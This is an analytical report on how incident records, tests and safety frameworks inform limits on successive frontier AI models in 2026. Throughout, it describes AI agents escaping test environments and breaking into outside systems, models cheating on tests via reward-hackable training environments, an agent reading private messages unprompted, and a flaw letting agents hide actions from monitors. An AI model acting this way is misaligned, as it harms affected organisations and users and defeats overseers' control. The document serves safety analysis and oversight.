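Models may be replaced even faster in future. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

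If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that arrives seven weeks after another can handle tasks about 36% longer. That difference is modest, so the older model's record may still be a fair guide to many of the newer one's faults. After eight replacements, which take about 13 months, the tasks are 12 times as long. An old record therefore becomes less useful gradually over successive releases.

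### What heavy use reveals within days

OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing successively more powerful systems so that the company could learn from real use and society could adapt gradually. This argument is strongest for common harms, because a popular model accumulates use much faster than an airliner or a drug.

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and each request has the same small chance of causing a particular harm. The rule of three gives the time the service must run to have a 95% chance of causing that harm at least once.

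| The harm occurs once in | Requests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million requests | 3 million | 43 minutes |
| 1 billion requests | 3 billion | 30 days |
| 10 billion requests | 30 billion | 300 days |
| 100 billion requests | 300 billion | 8 years |

In seven weeks the service handles 4.9 billion requests, enough to reveal any harm that occurs more often than about once in 1.6 billion. Replacing models hardly affects what analysts can learn about such harms, because each new model handles enough requests to reveal them within days or weeks. To learn about rarer harms, analysts have to combine the records of several models, so they need to know whether one model's record applies to the next.

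The table also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that a Meta employee discovered that Muse, the company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), had been reading private messages in the Signal app only when it reminded the employee to answer one. More than 24 posts on Meta's internal message boards reported unprompted actions by the agent. Meta called the access to Signal messages and the unprompted behaviour isolated incidents. If Muse had not sent the reminder, its access to the messages might have gone unnoticed, and its record would have looked clean.

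### Harms that the older model was too weak to cause

The claim that a new AI model is no worse than the one it replaces is plausible for some harms and close to false for others. A more capable model will probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But if someone asks it to help with an attack, or if it takes a harmful action by itself, its greater ability makes success more likely.

The difference can be large even when the improvement looks moderate. Suppose a certain harm requires a model to complete five steps in a row, and that an opportunity for it arises once in a billion requests. The older model completes each step 30% of the time and the newer one 90% of the time. Their chances of completing all five are

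0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The success rate per step has tripled, but the chance of the harm has risen 243-fold. At 100 million requests a day for seven weeks, the older model would cause an average of 0.01 cases, and so almost certainly none, while the newer one would cause about three. More use of the older model would not have helped much, because a million requests to a model that cannot complete the steps provide almost no evidence about one that can.

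An assessor should not give a single probability that a new model is no worse overall than the one it replaces. That figure would average a high probability that it is no worse on ordinary mistakes with a very low probability that it is no worse on the harms that greater ability makes possible, which may be the worst ones. The 737 MAX raised the same problem, but engineers could at least list the parts that Boeing had changed.

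Drugs are also easier to assess than AI models, as Carpenter and colleagues point out. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and have tests for it, so when a new drug may cause it, they mainly need to find out how often. Users may find new applications for an AI model after its release, and assessors cannot tell whether the new model is more likely to cause a harm they have never thought of.

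This danger may grow more slowly than test scores suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations adopt AI gradually, over decades, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. If so, a new model's abilities would reach hospitals or power stations only after others had had years to find its faults.

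Results from late 2026 partly support them. METR's new tests included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a useful evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which quotes Kapoor as unsurprised.

Performance in real work also lags behind test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, less than a tenth of the working week that METR's tests found for GPT-6 Astra. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is widening. If so, successive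 models differ less in practice than on tests, and the records of earlier models stay relevant for longer.

Slow adoption, however, does not protect against harm that occurs before release. The most serious incident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models that were not available to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on whether AI will soon speed up its own development, thezvi quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Customer use provides no evidence about those models, and staged release begins too late to limit what happens during their development.

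### Tests that differ from use

Companies can repeat the same tests on every new model, which would give regulators a series of comparable results. The series is useful only if behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use.

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and thought the wording of the instructions might affect how often the model cheated. A time horizon that depends on such choices is a poor measure of progress from one model to the next.

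Outside testers also get little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and used five tasks to examine whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not assess alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

Test results may also make a model look worse than it will be in use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and adds them to the public versions. Because such tests are run on a different system from the one customers use, their results are useful for assessing what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but seriously limited as evidence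 of how often customers will come to harm.

### Lessons that outlast a model

A company that replaces a model usually keeps its test environment, its monitoring staff and its procedures for responding to incidents. Experience with these can stay useful even if the model changes often.

Two incidents at OpenAI provide a rough comparison. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI then announced more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and more monitoring. On 20 September, an agent running on another internal model escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports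 that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but no automatic mechanism stopped the run, which continued for two more hours until staff intervened.

Detection time thus fell from days to minutes, even though the model was different. But the measures did not prevent the second escape, and two incidents are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the new monitoring. OpenAI also reports that the recorded time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after July. The increase shows that the company responded to the incident, but it does not show that its later models were safer.

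Other defences work against several companies' models at once. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Signal blocked screenshots of its app so that AI agents built into phones could not read private messages that way. The block applies to any such agent, even one running a new model. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called it incomplete because agents might get the same messages in other ways.

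The people who try to misuse AI also remain when the model changes, and a company that has seen what they attempt can look for it again. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus on the risks partly to the speed of technical change.

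Lessons about containment, like lessons about the model, can become outdated when the model is replaced. A barrier that stopped a weaker agent may not stop a stronger one. AI executives told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models often get past safeguards using techniques that may never have occurred to a human. The most durable lessons are probably those that do not depend on predicting the technique, such as stopping a run as soon as it contacts an unexpected address.

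### When use doubles every month

How fast a fleet grows limits what can be learned from its record, even when the model does not change. Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon is the future use that a clean record can support. Measured in calendar time, this horizon gets longer as the record does if the fleet grows steadily, but stays the same length if the fleet grows exponentially.

Suppose that total use doubles every month, so that after t months it is U × 2ᵗ, and that past use supports five times as much future use. The horizon ends at the date T when total use reaches six times its present level:

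U × 2ᵀ = 6 × U × 2ᵗ

T − t = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 months

The result does not depend on U or t. After a year without an accident, total use is 4,096 times what it was at the start, but the confidence still extends only 2.6 months ahead, because the use that the record has to cover grows as quickly as the record.

A stronger prior helps little. Raising it from 0.92 to about 0.95 would let past use support 100 times as much future use, but would lengthen the horizon only from 2.6 months to log₂ 101, or 6.7 months. To cover a full year, past use would have to support 4,095 times as much future use, and almost all the confidence would have to come from the prior.

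Monthly doubling is a plausible assumption for at least some users. OpenAI found that its median researcher's agent use, valued at the prices it charges customers, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. For heavy users, at the 90th percentile, it rose by 105%. If total use grew at these rates, the horizon would be log 6 ÷ log 1.62, or 3.7 months, for the median researcher and 2.5 months for the heavy user. These figures cover one month in one company and measure spending rather than the number of tasks, so growth elsewhere may be much slower.

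Each month of use without an accident moves the end of the horizon a month later. A developer that can withdraw a model within days may therefore be able to continue this way indefinitely. The method does not support a decision that takes a year to reverse, such as dismissing the staff who check an agent's work, because the horizon is much shorter than a year.

Exponential growth also hides slow harms. If cumulative use doubles every month, half of all use to date occurred in the last month and seven-eighths in the last three. A harm that takes three months to become visible could so far have appeared in only the earliest eighth of that use.

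Replacement creates a different problem because each new model starts with no record of its own. Suppose a company switches all its users to a new model in one day, and use stays constant for seven weeks. If clean past use supports five times as much future use, about eight days of clean operation are enough to support the remaining 41. Turnover hardly prevents learning here, and most of the risk without a supporting record falls in the first week.

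That result depends on a 92% prior probability that the model has no dangerous fault, which is more confidence than Bishop and colleagues expect in complex systems that rely on machine learning. With a prior of 50%, past use supports only a fifth as much future use, so it would take 41 days of clean operation to support the last eight days. The model would then spend most of its time at the top without enough clean operation to support the confidence its developer wants.

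### The incidents of 2026 as a record

A series of models can also provide its own operating history. Before releasing each model, a company judges that testing it will not affect anyone else's systems. If each release counts as one draw, the share of these judgements that prove wrong is a failure rate, which can guide how far to trust the next judgement. In Bishop and colleagues' terms, this rate is evidence about the chance that a safety claim is false.

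Several companies disclosed failures in 2026:

- OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days in July. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. According to Mills, OpenAI's systems also breached an Australian government website and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.
- Anthropic and Meta both found that their AI systems had broken into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).
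- Google's Gemini agents were involved in an unauthorised attempt to hack a nonprofit, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which does not report whether it succeeded.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports five known cases in July and August in which test agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta reached the systems of real organisations. Epoch AI's data include at least nine main models that these companies released in the first half of the year, so a reasonable guess for all of 2026 is about 20 releases. If each release counts as one draw, five failures in 20 draws give a 90% interval of 12% to 43% for the failure rate, using the Jeffreys prior. Even with 100 draws, the interval would be 2% to 10%.

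Both bands are far above the 1% chance of error in Bishop and colleagues' airliner example. If each judgement had been 99% reliable and the failures independent, the chance of five or more failures in 20 releases would have been about 1 in 700,000. An assessor should therefore have much less than 99% confidence in a developer's statement that its tests are isolated, until there is evidence that something has changed.

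The failures may not have been independent, though. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that one outside company was involved in the testing at all three. If a single weakness at that company caused every case, the record is closer to one failure than five, and one failure in 20 gives a band of about 1% to 18%. A shared cause would also make the lesson easier to apply to new models, because correcting it would protect every later model tested there. Shared causes were also a concern in the twin-engine record, but as a rare danger that the statistics could not measure, whereas here one may account for most of the failures.

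Releases are also an imperfect unit for calculating a failure rate. The July incident involved several models, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards, and a company may test a model thousands of times before releasing it, or never release it. Counting test runs instead would give a much lower rate, but that rate would be less useful to outsiders, who have to decide how far to trust a company's judgement about a whole model.

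### Why the count is incomplete

Published counts of these incidents differ enormously because they cover different events.

| Count | Events included | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Test agents at three companies reached outside organisations in July and August | Cross |
| 27 | Loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had made public by mid-November | IBTimes UK |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents in testing | California Attorney General |
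| Tens of thousands | Steps by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that outside evaluators would consider problematic | Mills |

OpenAI had therefore disclosed about a third of the cases it admitted to investigators. The larger figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it would continue to share information.

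The largest figure is the hardest to interpret because it comes from unnamed sources and includes both unsuccessful attempts and tests in which companies deliberately tried to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone, but the companies were still investigating, and the sources thought the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

The smaller counts depend on what companies notice and choose to publish. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, so a victim with weaker monitoring might never have reported it. A company that monitors more closely will also report more cases, so disclosures can rise while safety improves, and a company that reports nothing may have weak monitoring.

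There is no agreed definition of an incident either. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count drug side effects. AI companies use terms such as "loss of control" without a shared standard, so analysts cannot reliably add up different companies' figures or compare one year with the next.

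Rates from repeated tests avoid some of these problems because the number of attempts is known. Cross reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. A Jeffreys prior gives a range of about 5% to 13% for the underlying rate. According to Mills, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. The two rates do not show which models are safer, because Anthropic's tests gave the model a task it could not solve without escaping, and the institute's tests may have differed in many ways.

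Running the same test on successive models would give a fairer comparison. If one model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs and its successor in 0.75%, about 3,100 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. According to Mills, companies already conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A regulator could therefore learn within days whether a common kind of misbehaviour had become rarer, but not how often the models misbehave in ordinary use or what they could do if they escaped.

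## How limits on new AI models are set and loosened

Most limits on new AI models come from the companies that train them. Anthropic publishes a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI publishes one called the Preparedness Framework. Each lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have and the safeguards the company will add when a model has them. Both companies have also applied stricter safeguards when their tests had not shown whether a model needed them.

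### Precautionary ratings

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had used for any earlier model. The company designed ASL-3 for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

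Automatic filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of material about such weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. The weights are so large that copying them at a low speed would take a long time, which would give staff more chance to notice.

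Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy calls for the stricter standard when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic also wanted to test and refine the protections before it had to depend on them.

The company said it could remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Operating history could hardly replace such tests. Suppose that attacks of the relevant kind happen once every 30 years on average without AI, and that a dangerous model would make them ten times as frequent. The chance of a year without an attack would then be 72% if the model is dangerous and 97% if it makes no difference. An assessor who began by thinking the two cases equally likely would still put the chance that the model is dangerous at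 43% after a year without an attack.

Rapid replacement also makes the provision for removing safeguards less useful. New versions of Opus arrive every six to ten weeks, so by the time Anthropic had gathered enough evidence to clear one model, a more capable one would probably be in use and would need to be assessed too. A precaution adopted for one model can therefore become the standard for all its successors.

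In July 2025, OpenAI similarly gave a High rating for biological risk to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. The limits tightened even as the record of use grew, because that record came from weaker models than the one being launched.

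A provisional rating can also let a company avoid commitments that a definite one would trigger. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Anthropic for a change to its earlier promises. One reader agreed that Anthropic had changed its initial commitment, but asked whether the company had technically broken it, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3.

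### Restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI applied its strictest security to work involving Astra while it continued testing, and the further tests confirmed that the precaution was warranted.

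By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

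OpenAI released Astra despite the rating because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did not refuse about one request in 12. If an attacker's attempts were independent, eight of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. The 91.5% figure covers only refusals, and Astra has other defences, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts.

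OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 tests would put the upper bound on Astra's rate at 3%, and none in 1,000 would put it at 0.3%. OpenAI noted that the tests were run with the cyber safeguards off and that the results do not describe normal use.

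OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles the staged drug licence that Eichler and his colleagues proposed. OpenAI expected the first safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, so it meant the strictness to be temporary. It named the next group of users but did not state how many hours of testing, or how low a rate of misuse, would justify admitting them. On 5 November, it announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on its *Safety* page.

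### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped some of their own training and testing during 2026. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The tasks and the software around them make up a training environment.

| Company and period | What it stopped | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Rebuilt its checks and certified each repaired environment again |
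| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests, some internal ones, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Added automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Isolated its systems further and expanded monitoring |
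| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Had AI agents try to escape, and repaired the flaws they found |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it reinstated those environments only after repairing them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work.

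Anthropic then tested whether these faults mattered by training a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public Claude models. Cheating in training is therefore a useful precursor, like a damaged seal on the Shuttle, but unlike with the seal, Anthropic could test by experiment whether it led to worse behaviour. The experiment does not show how many faulty environments a model can train on safely. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine faults as false alarms.

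Anthropic admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us" of how badly its models would behave in the cyber incidents. It later added tests for that behaviour, including an impossible task in a badly configured environment. These tests would detect a repeat of the incidents but could still miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert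 is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Weitzman recommended for risks with an unknown worst case.

OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence that models behave as intended, but did not publish how much would be enough. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, once its new security and safety requirements were in place. The September escape came 23 days later. By California's account, the run continued for two hours, about twice as long as the August procedure should have allowed.

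Before resuming the second time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. According to its account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and reported finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is better evidence than a completed list of security measures, because the agents had tried to defeat the measures. But the standard is modest, since it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to find. By Littlewood's rule for repaired programs, the failure-free record also had to restart from zero after the repairs.

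In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found other weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

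Both companies have since built delays into their ordinary plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI had held back one version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). OpenAI's reviews depend on evidence about a model, whereas Anthropic chose the length of its postponement in advance.

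### A commitment withdrawn without new evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened one of its limits because of competition, not because of how its models had behaved. Its policy had included a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The revised policy no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

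The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. Customers would move to other models, and the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moves. OpenAI later made a related argument for common standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. The argument has some merit when rival models can cause the same harms. It has much less when a company's own unreleased model might escape during testing, because a pause removes that danger whatever competitors do.

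The main objection is that the new condition gives the least protection when competition is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety. If every developer adopted it, each could cite the others as a reason not to stop. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a developer's lead was significant.

The Sizewell B requirement also fell without better evidence about the software, but a separate backup justified the weaker figure. Anthropic's change reflected a different view of what a pause would achieve, and Anthropic did not identify a second layer of protection that made pausing less necessary.

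Anthropic still froze or paused parts of its work several times after dropping the pledge. These decisions show that it was willing to make some sacrifices for safety, and they may have done more than the pledge, which it might never have had to keep. But a regulator cannot rely on voluntary pauses.

### Safety margins and similar models in the European Union

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies did not write for themselves, sets out how developers who sign it should assess and limit severe risks. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the safety chapter applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which included all the most advanced models at the time.

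According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, before releasing a model the developer compares each severe risk with tiers it has defined in advance, estimates how far its safeguards reduce the risk, and adds a safety margin. It must consider earlier gaps or limitations in its tests and the chance that someone will get round the safeguards when it sets the margin. It then compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept.

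This puts uncertainty into the risk estimate and leaves the tolerance alone, as Nichols and Zeckhauser advised, although a margin can bring back the caution at every step that they criticised. It also makes past mistakes relevant, since a developer whose tests failed to detect dangerous behaviour should need a larger margin for its next model. The size could come from the weighted average that Bishop and colleagues use. Suppose that a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident, that one in four such estimates is wrong, and that the chance is 1 in 100 when the estimate is wrong. The expected risk is then

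0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0026

This is 26 times the developer's estimate. The one-in-four figure is the share of releases in the earlier rough count for 2026 where a company's test agents reached real organisations, but judging whether a test is isolated differs from estimating severe harm. If companies published both their estimates and their later mistakes, others could calculate a more appropriate figure. *Overview of the Code of Practice* reports that developers must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, which would let regulators make this comparison.

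Developers do not have to publish summaries of their safety work for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can also skip independent outside evaluation if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. They are also exempt if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

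Whether a new model counts as similar to an earlier one depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The relevant evidence is therefore mainly the earlier model's assessment, and the developer does not have to show that anyone used that model safely for a given time. In the terms of Littlewood and colleagues, accepting the comparison amounts to assuming that a no-worse-than claim is true, since the code does not require an estimate of the probability that the new model is worse.

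Benchmarks can miss differences that matter. Suppose one model completes each step of a harmful task 50% of the time and another 64% of the time, and a 100-question benchmark measures exactly this ability. The usual statistical test would fail to detect the gap about half the time. But if the task requires five successful steps in a row, the first model would complete it 3.1% of the time and the second 10.7%, more than three times as often. A benchmark comparison is much more convincing when one model is a smaller or less capable version of another that evaluators have already examined closely.

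### Numerical limits on AI risk

A regulator could instead set a maximum risk directly. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses such limits. For example, a company might have to ensure that its model does not raise the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because the limits refer to the harm itself, but they think nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough. They therefore advise companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most decisions on capability tests. Under this proposal, uncertainty changes what a company measures but doesn't make the acceptable level of risk stricter. They think regulators have the most legitimacy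 to set that level, and that risk estimates should play a more direct part if they become more reliable.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued that developers should agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold.

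The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a 20% chance has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score means better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity early in training, without letting the model act in the world, and can compare models tested on the same text.

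But perplexity measures ability, which is only indirectly connected with danger. No formula like the one for twin-engine airliners relates how well a model predicts text to the chance that it escapes or helps an attacker. Two models with equal perplexity may also behave very differently after reinforcement learning. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and the scheme's usefulness will depend largely on them.

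Its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which is easier to measure. Testers could plant unauthorised actions and count how many the monitors miss. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 1%. This would be useful evidence about the attempts testers thought of, but a capable model might hide its actions better.

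### Four features of a limit that evidence can loosen

The rule for twin-engine airliners has four features that let evidence change the limit: a measured quantity, a threshold, a required amount of use and a trigger for tightening. The next table shows which of these features each AI scheme has.

| Scheme | Measured quantity | Threshold | Required amount of use | Trigger for tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
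| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Partly: tests of weapons-related ability | Partly: described in words | No | Yes: the company has not shown that a model is far enough below the threshold |
| OpenAI's High and Critical ratings | Partly: tests of dangerous abilities | Partly: described in words | No | Yes: the company cannot rule out the higher level |
| The pauses of 2026 | Partly: flaws found in tests and reviews | No published pass mark | No | Partly: escapes and unresolved alerts, as the company judges them |
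| EU Code of Practice | Partly: benchmark scores and estimated risks | Partly: the developer sets it in advance | No | Partly: monitoring after release feeds into the risk analysis |
| Koessler and colleagues' risk limits | Yes, but hard to estimate: probability and size of harm | Yes, with the figure still to be chosen | No | Yes: the estimated risk exceeds the limit |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Yes: perplexity | Not yet set | No | Yes: a model approaches a threshold before monitoring is good enough |

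The schemes are better at tightening limits than at loosening them. A company can tighten limits as soon as it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and in the 2026 pauses companies acted within days or weeks of an incident. They have mostly loosened limits on the basis of completed repairs, new safeguards and their own judgement. None of the schemes requires a stated amount of use without failure before a company loosens limits.

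The reason for this omission is that a regulator cannot sensibly ask the public to use a model that might help attackers in order to build up a record of time without an attack. But companies could count supervised use by trusted testers, or a model's work on internal tasks, where staff can stop it. They already have many such tasks, and the monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in August could record the failures.

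According to Gangwar, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. If the model completed 100,000 monitored tasks a day during the wait without a serious violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 1 in 470,000 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, the bound would be 100 times higher, about 1 in 4,700. Anthropic could get the same amount of evidence for every model by fixing the number of tasks in advance instead of the number of days.
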